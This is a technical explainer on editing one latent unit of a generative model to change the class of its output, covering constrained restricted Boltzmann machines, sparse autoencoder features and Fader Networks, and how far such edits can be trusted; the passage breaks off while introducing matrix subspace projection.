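# Editing a single latent unit to change the class of generated data: methods, conditions and limits of trust

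## What it means to edit one latent unit

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as pictures of faces, passages of text or protein sequences. It computes many internal values before producing its output. Editing a latent unit means setting one of these values by hand and letting the model compute the output from there, in the hope of changing one property and leaving the rest as it was. People do this to make data with a property they want, to see how a picture would look if one thing about it were different, or to learn how the model works.

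Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2023), in *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, trained a model on small black-and-white versions of celebrity photographs so that one internal on/off unit carried the label "eyeglasses". They had the model generate a sequence of faces, each a modified version of the one before, and flipped the unit halfway through. Flipping such a unit adds glasses to a bare face or removes them, depending on the direction. Right after the flip, most of the other facial features were unchanged.

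### Models, codes and units

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model as a neural network that approximates the unknown probability distribution behind a dataset. Training adjusts the network until its outputs follow roughly the same distribution as the data. The trained network can then generate any number of new samples.

Many of these models use latent variables, which are quantities that don't appear in the data but account for what varies in it, such as an object's shape or colour. The decoder turns latent values into data, and an encoder finds latent values for a given piece of data. Someone can edit generated pictures without an encoder, but to add glasses to a face in a real photograph, they need an encoder or a substitute to find the photograph's latent values first.

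A latent unit is one internal variable of a generative model whose value an editor can set by hand. Editing it is more practical than editing the image directly. Adding glasses pixel by pixel means changing hundreds of pixels together, and nearly all the ways of changing them produce something that is no longer a face. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2017) make the same point about pose, age and expression in *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work*. They explain that latent values describe an image in compressed form, so a small change to them can produce a large, coherent change in the picture.

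What counts as a unit depends on the kind of model, and five kinds matter here.

The eyeglasses edit uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a visible layer that holds the data and a hidden layer made up of the latent units. In the simplest version, each latent unit is either 0 or 1. Weights connect the two layers, but units within a layer are not connected to each other. The model assigns every joint setting of the two layers an energy E and a probability proportional to e^(−E), so settings with lower energy are more likely. Sampling alternates between redrawing the hidden layer given the visible one and redrawing the visible layer given the hidden one.

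A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each data point, the encoder outputs a distribution over latent codes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping these distributions close to a simple one, usually a Gaussian. A latent unit is one coordinate of the code, and it can take any real value.

A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's output. The standard design has no encoder. The random vector often contains about 100 numbers, according to *Generative AI in Depth* (2025). A latent unit may be one of those numbers or one channel, which is one of the stacked maps of values that the generator computes while producing the image.

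A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. In a basic diffusion model, the noisy picture at every step has as many dimensions as the finished one, so there is no short code to edit. Editors can instead change the activations, the values that the denoising network computes internally at each step.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. Here too, the values one can edit are activations, and people usually call a single entry in an inner layer a neuron.

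### Raw units, directions and sparse autoencoder features

All the units just listed are raw units: the architecture supplies them, and nobody had to look for them. An editor can also move many raw units at once in fixed proportions. Write z for the vector of all the latent values and n for a vector of length one. The edit is then

z′ = z + αn

where α is the edit strength, the distance moved from the original value. If n has a single non-zero entry, this is an edit of one raw unit. If it has many, it is an edit along a direction.

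Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, edited faces by moving along directions in the latent space. They took a trained face generator with a 512-number input vector, used a separate network to score half a million generated faces for glasses, age and other attributes, and fitted a flat boundary in the latent space between faces with and without each attribute. The direction n is perpendicular to that boundary. The user adjusts one setting, but this generally changes all 512 numbers. The distinction doesn't affect someone who only wants the picture, but it matters for explaining what a part of the model does, because a raw unit is a part of the model, whereas the editor chose the direction from infinitely many.

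Sparse autoencoder features sit somewhere between the two. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activities f₁, f₂, and so on, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Its decoder rebuilds x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the activations when it is active. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity, and the activity penalty keeps most features inactive. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on one layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

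Editing with a feature means clamping it, or holding its activity at a chosen value c while the rest of the model runs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses this procedure. Every other term in the sum above stays the same, so the rebuilt activation moves by exactly (c − fᵢ)dᵢ. A feature is therefore both one unit of the dictionary and a direction through many raw units. Unlike a direction such as Shen's, it comes from a dictionary trained on a general objective, before anyone has named an attribute. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes features from raw units, since the architecture fixes the neurons, whereas training produces the features and the experimenter decides how many there are.

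People do this because raw units seldom stand for one thing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes this problem, usually called polysemanticity, in which one neuron mixes several unrelated concepts and one concept may be spread across many neurons. A common explanation, which Templeton and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis, is that networks represent concepts as directions and fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by making those directions almost perpendicular. If that is right, there are too few raw units for each concept to have its own.

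It is still debatable whether features are better units to edit than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a language model's circuits are already sparse when described in raw neurons, and that nobody knows how much sparse autoencoders improve on this. Features are also incomplete. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% outside any feature that an editor could clamp.

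### What should change and what should not

The target attribute is the property or class that the edit is meant to change. The other features are everything about the sample that the edit is meant to leave alone ("feature" here does not mean a sparse autoencoder's feature), and collateral change is any change in them that the edit causes. The editor has to decide which changes belong to the target attribute. Adding glasses to a face, for example, hides part of the eyebrows and may cast a shadow on the cheek. It would be odd to count either effect as collateral change, but a new hairline would count.

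When Shen and colleagues moved a face along the eyeglasses direction, its age and gender also changed. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align (0 for perpendicular, 1 for identical), and it was 0.38 between eyeglasses and age and 0.52 between eyeglasses and gender. The likely source is the training photographs, in which older men wore glasses more often than other people. Subtracting the age and gender components from the eyeglasses direction let them add glasses while leaving age and gender largely unchanged, but this method protects only the attributes the editor specifies.

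A disentangled representation avoids this trouble because each unit carries one attribute, and each attribute sits in one or a few units. Ordinary training does not reliably produce such a representation. Before changing the training, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues fitted standard Boltzmann machines to four kinds of data. A simple classifier could recover the class from the whole hidden layer, but the information was spread across many units. On the handwritten digits and the simulated magnets, some units correlated strongly with the class, but setting the few best ones was not enough to determine the class of the output.

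### Control, isolation and interpretation

Suppose a viewer sees two pictures of the same face, one with glasses and one without, and is told that a single unit made the difference. The viewer is likely to believe three claims: that setting the unit changes the target attribute (control), that it changes nothing else (isolation), and that the unit is how the model itself represents the attribute (interpretation). The pictures directly support control. They support isolation only as far as the eye can judge, and they provide very little evidence for interpretation.

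An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a model generates cartoon faces with or without glasses and grey hair, and everyone with glasses in its training data had grey hair. The model has three on/off units. Unit A draws glasses and grey hair together, and it produces all the glasses in the model's ordinary output. Unit B draws only glasses, but it is left over from training and never turns on unless someone edits it. Unit C turns on whenever A does, but it has no outgoing connections.

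Switching on unit A gives a dark-haired face glasses but also turns its hair grey, so the edit achieves control without isolation. Switching on unit B adds glasses and leaves the hair dark, which achieves both. However, B is off in every face with glasses that the model generates unaided, and deleting it would change none of them, so B is not how this model represents glasses. An observer can tell without error from unit C's value whether a face has glasses, but forcing C on does nothing. C also passes any test of isolation, because forcing it on leaves every feature unchanged. A measure of how well an edit preserves other features is therefore uninformative unless the target attribute is known to have changed.

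Real experiments show the same gaps. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure control and isolation separately. They take a request such as "red dress", pick one sparse autoencoder feature in an image diffusion model, and add its decoder direction only in the part of the picture where the dress is. One score measures how far that region moved towards the request, and the other measures how much the picture changed outside it. In one example, doubling the edit strength brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the change outside. The two scores miss unwanted changes inside the region, such as a change to the dress's cut as well as its colour, because the second score covers only the area outside.

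It is harder to check what a unit represents than whether editing it controls the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a successful intervention of this kind finds a "control handle". The handle may move several concepts together, it may be one of many that would work, and it may work by a route that the model does not normally use, as unit B does. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example from language models. Editing at chosen locations made a model's answers more truthful, and the evidence seemed to point to a single attention head (a small component that moves information between tokens). But several heads met the same standard, so the edit's success was not evidence that truthfulness was located in any one of them.

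Knowing where in a model an output is determined does not guarantee control over it either. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied how five language models select a plus or minus sign in written mathematics. In all five, the sign is determined in identifiable late layers and along a single direction, but the same intervention at those layers succeeded between 4% and 93% of the time, depending on the model.

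Single features can differ just as widely. Arad and colleagues give each feature of a language model two scores. The first measures how well the words that activate the feature match the words its decoder direction promotes. The second measures how strongly raising the feature's activation promotes those same decoder words in the output. Few features score high on both. A feature that responds to the word "primary" scored 0.82 on the first measure and almost zero on the second, and when they raised its activation strongly, the model kept repeating the word "school". A feature for "hair" scored zero on the first and 0.81 on the second, and raising it moderately produced a readable sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

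## Training a restricted Boltzmann machine so that one unit carries the class

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained a restricted Boltzmann machine so that one hidden unit would control whether a face has glasses, instead of searching a finished model for such a unit. Throughout training, they prevented every other hidden unit from responding, on average, to whether a face has glasses. The remaining unit, called the released unit, was free to encode that difference. They applied the same procedure to simulated magnets, handwritten digits and protein sequences. Because a restricted Boltzmann machine is simple enough to analyse on paper, they could also work out how the restriction changes the model and what the model loses as a result.

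### The energy function and Gibbs sampling

Write v₁, v₂, … for the visible units (here, pixels) and h₁, h₂, … for the hidden units, all of them 0 or 1. The energy of a joint setting is

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼhⱼ − Σⱼ Iⱼhⱼ, where Iⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ.

The biases gᵢ and θⱼ make individual units more or less likely to be on, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j. The weights of hidden unit j form a vector wⱼ with one entry per pixel, and the input the unit receives from the picture v is the dot product Iⱼ = wⱼ·v. This input is large when pixels are on where the weights are positive and off where they are negative.

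Turning hidden unit j on lowers the energy by θⱼ + Iⱼ. Probability is proportional to e^(−E), so the odds of on against off are e^(θⱼ + Iⱼ) to 1, which gives

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θⱼ − Iⱼ)).

The formula for a pixel has the same form, with gᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ in place of θⱼ + Iⱼ. Since units within a layer are not connected to each other, a program can sample a whole layer at once.

Gibbs sampling, the alternating sampling described earlier, uses these two formulas and starts from a random picture or a real one. Each picture depends on the one before, so consecutive pictures resemble each other. After enough steps, the pictures follow the model's distribution, whichever picture the sampling started from.

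Training also uses this sampling. To raise the likelihood of the data, the algorithm increases wᵢⱼ when pixel i and unit j are on together more often for real pictures than for the model's own samples, and decreases it when they are on together less often. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues used persistent contrastive divergence, keeping 100 chains running throughout training and advancing them after every update.

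Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025), in *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, warn that training of this general kind can reach a high likelihood and still give a poor generator, mainly because the chains are too short to converge. According to *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021), most published machines have this problem, and their long-run samples differ significantly from the data. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) reports that convergence is hardest to achieve on highly structured data, such as protein sequences. This matters for editing because the edit is itself a run of Gibbs sampling, and its result depends on how long the chain runs as well as on the unit.

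### Why ordinary training spreads the class over many units

The likelihood depends only on how well the model reproduces the pictures, so maximizing it doesn't specifically favor giving the class its own unit. Training tends to produce units that each represent a small part of a picture. Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained a machine with 400 hidden units on handwritten digits. In a typical generated digit, about 240 units were silent and about 20 were strongly active, each contributing something like a short pen stroke. Several digits can share a stroke, so the class depends on which strokes are combined.

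Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025) found something similar with musical scores in *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*. They switched on hidden units one at a time and computed the music each one made more likely. The units mainly encoded local patterns of timing and pitch, and did not correspond to melodies, chords or keys.

The ordinary machines that Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained for comparison also spread information about the class across units. In the protein machine, individual units correlated only weakly with the class. In the magnet machine, flipping the unit that correlated best with the direction of magnetisation did not reverse the magnetisation.

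### The linear constraint

Suppose that some of the data have a label u, which is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and let angle brackets stand for an average over those data. The input to hidden unit j is uncorrelated with the label when

⟨uIⱼ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨Iⱼ⟩ = 0.

Because Iⱼ is a weighted sum of pixels, the left-hand side equals wⱼ·q, where

q = ⟨uv⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨v⟩.

This q is the class-difference vector. If a fraction p of the labelled data belongs to class 1, and m₀ and m₁ are the average pictures of classes 0 and 1, then ⟨uv⟩ = pm₁ and ⟨v⟩ = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀. Substituting these gives q = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), so q points from the average picture of class 0 towards that of class 1. The linear constraint is wⱼ·q = 0 for every hidden unit except the released one.

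To enforce it, the training program makes an ordinary update and then removes from each constrained weight vector whatever part lies along q:

w′ = w − [(w·q)/(q·q)] q.

In an invented example with three pixels, the average picture is (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) for class 0 and (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) for class 1. The classes have equally many examples, so p(1 − p) = 0.25 and q = 0.25 × (0.6, 0, −0.6) = (0.15, 0, −0.15). A hidden unit with weights (1, 2, 0) has an average input of 1.2 in class 0 and 1.8 in class 1, so it responds to the class. Since w·q = 0.15 and q·q = 0.045, the projection subtracts (0.15/0.045)q = (0.5, 0, −0.5) from the weights. The new weights are (0.5, 2, 0.5), which give an average input of 1.5 in both classes.

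The projection does not change the middle weight, because the middle pixel is on equally often in both classes. The unit can still respond to anything that does not lie along q. Only the released unit's weights may have a component along q, and training is likely to give them one, because a model that cannot separate the two class averages fits the data badly. On the digits, the released unit's trained weights were close to a multiple of q.

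The procedure needs labels only to compute q. After that, training is standard except for one extra projection per update, and it takes about the same amount of computation. JuliaHub's *AdvRBMs Julia package* implements the linear constraint and the quadratic one described below.

### What the constraint hides from a classifier

The linear constraint holds exactly when a logistic classifier can predict the label u from the constrained units' inputs I no better than by constant guessing. Such a classifier turns a weighted sum a·I + b into a probability. If it ignores the inputs (a = 0), its best prediction is always the share of class 1. At that constant prediction, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a is ⟨uI⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨I⟩, which the constraint sets to zero. If any entry were non-zero, a small change in a would improve the prediction. If every entry is zero, the constant prediction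 is optimal because the log-likelihood is concave. Adversarial training, the main rival method, would train such a classifier alongside the model and penalise the model whenever the classifier succeeded. The projection gives the same protection against linear classifiers without training one.

*LEACE* (2023) proves a more general version, for any number of classes and any convex loss. Replacing each of a linear classifier's predictions with the average prediction for that example's class cannot increase a convex loss. If all the classes have the same average input, these average predictions are equal, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant prediction.

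He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that linear classifiers are guaranteed to fail to find the class only on the data used to compute the averages, that nonlinear classifiers may still succeed, and that a linear score can still help to rank examples. They also found, with embeddings of CelebA faces, that an attribute erased this way often remained readable among faces that share a second, correlated attribute.

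The three-pixel case can show how information about the class survives. Suppose that exactly one of the two outer pixels is always on in class 1, while the two vary independently in class 0. The averages are unchanged, so q is too. With the projected weights (0.5, 2, 0.5), the outer pixels always contribute 0.5 to the input in class 1. In class 0 they contribute 0 or 1 in 32% of the pictures, although their average contribution is still 0.5. If the middle pixel is on half the time, independently of the others, an input of exactly 0 occurs only in class 0. The rule "class 0 if the input is below 0.25, otherwise class 1" is then right 54% of the time, while logistic regression on the same input does no better than chance.

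### The quadratic constraint

The two classes in this last example have equal average inputs but different variances, 1.08 in class 0 and 1.00 in class 1. A classifier that can use squares and products of inputs would pick this up. The quadratic constraint removes such differences. Define the matrix

Q = ⟨uvvᵀ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨vvᵀ⟩,

which does for products of two pixels what q does for single pixels, and require wⱼ·Qwₖ = 0 for every pair of constrained units j and k. Together with the linear constraint, this gives their inputs the same covariances in both classes.

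No simple projection enforces this constraint, so Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues added the squared violation to the training objective as a penalty with a weight of 100. Weights of 10 and 1,000 gave similar results. Q is also harder to estimate than q because it has an entry for every pair of pixels. On images of the digits 0 and 1, only about 60 of 784 eigenvalues could be distinguished from sampling noise for each digit.

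Constraints of third order and higher are possible, but requiring that no information about the class remain can be too strict. For example, if the data are standard Gaussian vectors labelled by whether their length exceeds 1, every direction carries a little information about the label, and only a machine with all its weights at zero removes it completely. But if the data are Gaussian and the label comes from a linear rule with logistic noise, the linear constraint alone removes all information about the label. Most of the experiments use the linear constraint.

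### More than two classes

With D classes, each class d gets its own vector q_d, computed by treating that class as 1 and all the others as 0. These vectors add up to zero, so only D − 1 are independent, and D − 1 released units are enough. Each released unit's weights can have a component along one q_d but must be orthogonal to the others. The remaining hidden units' weights must be orthogonal to every q_d. Switching on one released unit selects its class, and switching them all off selects the remaining class. Using three released units for the digits 0 to 3, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues moved samples from 1 to 2, then to 3, and finally to 0 by turning all three units off.

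### Making the edit

Once the machine is trained, an edit with a single released unit takes four steps.

1. Find out which value of the released unit goes with which class. Training does not settle this, since reversing the sign of the unit's weights and adjusting the biases gives the same distribution of pictures.
2. Start from a picture, clamp the released unit at the value for that picture's class, and run Gibbs sampling on everything else.
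3. Flip the released unit.
4. Continue sampling with the unit clamped at its new value, and save pictures at short intervals.

The released unit has weights w*, and turning it on adds w*ᵢ to the log-odds that pixel i is on. The first picture drawn after the flip therefore differs mostly where those weights are large. The other hidden units have not yet changed, so the picture still looks like the same face.

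The next half-step redraws the other hidden units from the new picture. The procedure does not fix the hairline, pose or age. They persist for a time because Gibbs sampling changes a picture gradually, and they would drift in the same way without the flip. Too few steps may give a face with half-formed glasses, and too many give a different person wearing glasses. In the long run, clamping the released unit is the same as sampling from the model's distribution given that unit's value, so features that usually accompany the class in the data can change with it.

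This also suggests an easy control, which is to run a second chain from the same state without the flip and compare how far each chain has moved after the same number of steps. The collateral change is only how much further the flipped chain has moved.

### The four experiments

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with labels for 40 attributes. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues reduced the photographs to 64 × 64 black-and-white pixels and trained separate machines for eyeglasses and smiling, each with 5,000 hidden units. They saved a picture every three Gibbs steps for glasses and every five for smiling. Flipping the released unit worked similarly for both attributes.

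They judged both edits by looking at the pictures. Their one measurement on the generated faces was each sample's position along q. The samples formed two peaks, one for each value of the released unit. This is weak evidence of control, because the released unit's weights correlate with q and so push the samples along the direction being measured. A separate classifier for glasses would have been a better test. They report no measurement of isolation, although they could have used CelebA's other 39 labels to train classifiers for beards and other attributes and compared the scores before and after the flip.

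The second dataset comes from the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet as a square grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. At low temperature most spins point the same way, which gives the grid a net magnetisation, while at high temperature the up and down spins nearly cancel. The class is the sign of the magnetisation. Every site is equivalent, so all entries of q are equal and the linear constraint only requires the weights of each constrained unit to add up to zero. Training gave the released unit nearly equal weights to all sites, and flipping it reversed the magnetisation.

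Across a range of temperatures, the magnetisation, heat capacity and susceptibility of the generated samples matched those of the true Ising model, so the constrained machine still describes the magnet correctly. Because these quantities are averages over many samples, they don't measure how much of a particular configuration survives flipping the class unit.

For the magnet, the released unit's weights could also be predicted from first principles. Without the released unit, the constrained units behave approximately like a magnet with an extra penalty on net magnetisation, which the released unit has to cancel. Setting this penalty equal to the pull of a spin's four neighbours gives w* = 4β|m|, where β is the inverse temperature and m is the average magnetisation per spin. The trained weights agreed well with this formula.

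The digit experiment used a machine with 400 hidden units, trained on images of 0s and 1s. An ordinary machine, once started on one digit, hardly ever moved to the other. With a released unit, the digit stayed the same until the unit was flipped, then changed after a short transition. Each generated picture was scored by its likelihood under two other machines, one trained only on 0s and one only on 1s. The generated digits scored about as well as real ones. This is a better test than the one for faces because the scoring machines are separate from the edited one, but it measures only class and quality. Nobody measured whether the slant or thickness of the strokes carried over from the old digit to the new one.

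The proteins provide the only numerical evidence that something other than the class persists after a flip. The KH domain, a part of many proteins, binds DNA or RNA. The dataset has about 11,000 sequences from bacteria and 38,000 from eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). The authors reweighted the sequences so that both classes counted equally. Each aligned sequence has 62 positions, each holding one of 20 amino acids or a gap. The released unit's weights reflected average differences between the classes. For example, bacterial sequences often lack a segment around positions 35 to 40, and the unit had negative weights for gaps there. The weights did not reflect a loop that both classes share.

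With the released unit held at either value, 10,000 generated sequences closely matched the amino acid frequencies of the corresponding natural class at each position. The authors then started chains from natural sequences and flipped the unit after 512 steps. They tracked each sequence's class, as predicted by a linear classifier that did well on held-out natural sequences, and its likelihood under an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine trained on the whole family. The class switched faster than the likelihood settled, which they take to suggest that the sequences kept other features for a while after changing class.

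That reading is plausible but indirect, because the likelihood is a single number for the whole sequence and can't show which features persisted. A slow recovery could also mean that the sequences passed through unlikely intermediates on the way to the new class. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, indicated that sequences from the ordinary machine and from a machine with every unit constrained should fold correctly. The paper reports no such check for sequences just after a flip, where an unlikely intermediate would matter most to someone designing a protein.

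### What it costs to concentrate the class

Restricting the weights cannot improve the best possible fit to the data and may worsen it. To measure how much, the experiments compared three machines: an ordinary one, one with a single released unit, and one in which every hidden unit obeys the linear constraint. The last largely erases the class. It generates faces with darkened or closed-looking eyes that could pass for either class, digits that are blurred mixtures of 0 and 1, and magnets with no net magnetisation at any temperature.

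The table gives the drop in log-likelihood relative to the ordinary machine and, in brackets, that drop as a percentage of the ordinary machine's log-likelihood. The authors did not compute the drop for CelebA.

| Data | Erasing the class | Concentrating it in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, per pixel | 0.016 (30%) | 0.005 (10%) |
| Ising magnets, per spin | 0.18 (40%) | about 0 (0%) |
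| KH proteins, per position | 0.09 (6%) | 0.04 (3%) |

Releasing one unit recovers most of the loss for the digits, about half for the proteins and nearly all for the magnets. The magnet figures are for a temperature near the one where net magnetisation appears. At high temperature, the sign of the magnetisation hardly affects the data, so erasing it causes little loss.

A simplified machine helps explain where the losses come from. In it, the released unit is +1 or −1 and every other unit, visible or hidden, is Gaussian. It models the data as two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The released unit accounts for the distance between the clouds, and the other hidden units account for the spread within them. Training aligns the weights of these other hidden units with the main directions of spread. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of a suitably scaled covariance matrix, computed after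 moving the two clouds onto the same centre. Each eigenvalue λ above 1 that a hidden unit captures adds ½(λ − 1 − log λ) to the log-likelihood.

The constraint removes the direction q from this matrix. A result in linear algebra, the Poincaré separation theorem, says that the new eigenvalues λ′ interleave with the old ones:

λ₁ ≥ λ′₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ′₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N ≥ λ′_N = 0.

Each eigenvalue can therefore fall, but no further than the old value of the next one down, so the sum of the contributions can fall by at most the largest eigenvalue's original contribution. The actual loss depends on the angle between q and the main directions of spread. If q is perpendicular to all the directions that the hidden units capture, there is no loss. The loss is greater if members of the same class also differ from each other along q, because a single on/off unit can't represent that graded variation and the constraint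 prevents the other units from representing it.

When no unit is released, the machine also can no longer model the distance between the clouds, so erasing the class lowers the likelihood of the data more than concentrating it does. The relative losses in likelihood for the simplified machine were fairly close to the numerical estimates for the real machines.

### How many labels it takes

Only q depends on the labels, and q is a difference between two averages, which a small sample can estimate well. The authors measured the quality of an estimate by its cosine with the q from the full labelled dataset. Their derivation gives, for B labelled examples in each class,

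cosine ≈ [1 + T/(B‖m₀ − m₁‖²)]^(−1/2),

where T is the total variance of all the pixels, added over both classes. The estimate is good when the class averages are far apart compared with the spread within the classes. In the three-pixel case, T is 1.14 and the squared distance between the averages is 0.72. One example per class gives a cosine of about 0.62, and ten per class give 0.93.

On the digits, the average cosine never fell below about 0.6, even with the smallest samples. In machines trained with two of these rough estimates of q, the released unit still controlled the digit, though the poorer estimate gave noisier images. Ordinary machines trained only on the few labelled digits overfitted badly because they could not use the unlabelled ones. Results on the protein data were similar.

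Rosset, Weigt and Zamponi (2025), in *From Scarce Functional Labels to Label-Aware Generation in Homologous Protein Families*, got a less favourable result with a different design. Their machine has a label variable connected to the hidden layer, and they clamp this variable during sampling. Their main test used eight classes within one large protein family. When they labelled only 100 or 1,000 sequences, the samples for different classes largely overlapped, so they had a classifier fill in the missing labels before training. With 1,000 true labels, the machine then reproduced the classes reasonably well. With 100, it did so when the labelled sequences could be up to 70% identical to the rest, but not when the limit was 40%.

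The two results don't contradict each other, because eight subtle classes are harder to separate than two broad ones. But they show that the number of labels isn't all that matters. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues drew their small samples at random from the labelled data, and their formula assumes random draws. In practice, labels often come from whatever people happened to study. If all the labelled bacterial proteins came from a few related species, q would also include features peculiar to those species, and the released unit would learn them as part of the class.

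### What remains in the other units

The released unit does not hold all the information about the class. In a machine trained on digits, with every unit under the linear constraint, a linear classifier trained on the machine's inputs failed to recover the digit, as the theory requires, but sufficiently large networks recovered it with maximum accuracy. Under the quadratic constraint, the larger classifiers had moderate success but recovered much less than the full one bit of information, and the machine's samples were worse. Classifiers could also partly recover the sign of the magnetisation in the magnets at low temperature.

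The constrained units therefore still vary with the class, through combinations that the linear constraint does not restrict. After the class unit flips, some constrained units have to change before the sample is typical of its new class. This is another reason the edit needs several rounds of sampling. It also means that the constrained units do not represent only features unrelated to the class.

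Their other caveat is that the released unit learns a prototype, the average difference between the classes, because its weights line up with q. For glasses, this is a blurred pattern around the eyes rather than any particular pair of frames. Many researchers think prototypes represent data less well than the stroke-like parts that Tubiana and Monasson found, which can combine in many ways. The authors reply that a prototype is very effective for switching the class, and that the many constrained units can still combine to supply the detail.

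This defence works only when the classes have different averages. In the example of Gaussian vectors labelled by their length, both classes have the same average, so q is zero. The linear constraint then restricts nothing, and nothing makes training encode the class in the released unit.

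## Other ways to train a unit that carries one attribute

The linear constraint removes only the difference between the class averages from the constrained hidden units. Other training methods remove more or less than that, depending mainly on what labels they use. The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers have since tested them on harder data and built successors around diffusion models.

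### Fader Networks

In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) trained an autoencoder whose decoder receives the attribute as a separate input. An encoder E turns a photograph x into a code E(x). A decoder D rebuilds the photograph from the code and a label y, which is 1 for a face with glasses and 0 for a face without. To edit a photograph, the user encodes it and gives the decoder a different y. The latent unit is therefore y, and the code is supposed to hold everything else.

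If the networks learn only to reconstruct photographs, changing y has no effect. The code already contains the glasses, so the decoder can ignore the label. Lample and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, a network that learns to predict y from E(x) by minimising −log P(y | E(x)). Meanwhile, the encoder and decoder minimise

‖D(E(x), y) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − y | E(x)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is small when the discriminator assigns a high probability to the wrong label, so it pushes the encoder to remove whatever information the discriminator has been using. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

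The decoder then has to use y. If the removal works perfectly, a face has the same code with and without glasses. From the code alone, the decoder could do no better under squared error than an average of the two pictures, with half-transparent glasses. With y, it can reduce its error by drawing glasses when y is 1 and leaving them out when y is 0. The training data doesn't need to contain both pictures of any one person.

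The decoder can also fit the glasses to the face. Lample and colleagues saw frames of different shapes and colours on different people, whereas the released unit of the Boltzmann machine produces one blurred prototype.

But perfect removal has a side effect. Suppose 60% of the people with glasses in the training data are old, but only 20% of those without glasses are. A code that reveals age would help the discriminator predict glasses, so the encoder has to remove some information about age too. The decoder then has to infer part of a person's age from y, and adding glasses makes the face look older. In *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out this kind of change in published pictures from another adversarially trained autoencoder, where changing the glasses setting made one face look older and another more masculine.

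Training is also sensitive to λ, since a large value blurs the pictures and a small one weakens the edits. Lample and colleagues started λ at zero and raised it to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 updates. Without this gradual increase, the discriminator disrupted the encoder's training even when λ was low.

Paid raters judged the results. The accuracy column shows how often they saw the attribute value the edit was meant to produce, and the naturalness column shows how often they took the edited picture for a real photograph.

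| Edited attribute | Accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 97.1% | 31.4% |
| Glasses | 76.6% | 45.3% |
| Open mouth | 66.2% | 79.0% |

For unedited photographs, both figures were around 90% or higher. The edits that raters recognised most reliably also looked the least natural, although three attributes are too few to establish a pattern. Lample and colleagues did not test whether the edits preserved the person's identity. They argued that the model reconstructed unedited faces very accurately and that they had noticed no problem. But accurate reconstruction with the original y doesn't show whether identity is preserved when y changes.

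A failing discriminator also doesn't prove that the attribute is gone from the code. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the discriminator used in training had fallen to 49.0% accuracy, about the level of guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the encoder was finished, reached 56.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem and gives as likely causes a discriminator with too little capacity and an attribute that is correlated with what the model has to predict. In a Fader Network, attribute information left in the code can contradict y, so an edit may remove the glasses only partly. Training a new classifier on the finished codes can check for this and takes little compute.

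### Matrix subspace projection

Li and colleagues separate the attributes from the rest of the code without a discriminator. Let z be an autoencoder's code and y a list of labels, one for each attribute. Their method learns a matrix M with one row per attribute by adding this to the reconstruction error:

‖Mz − y‖² + ‖z − Mᵀy‖².

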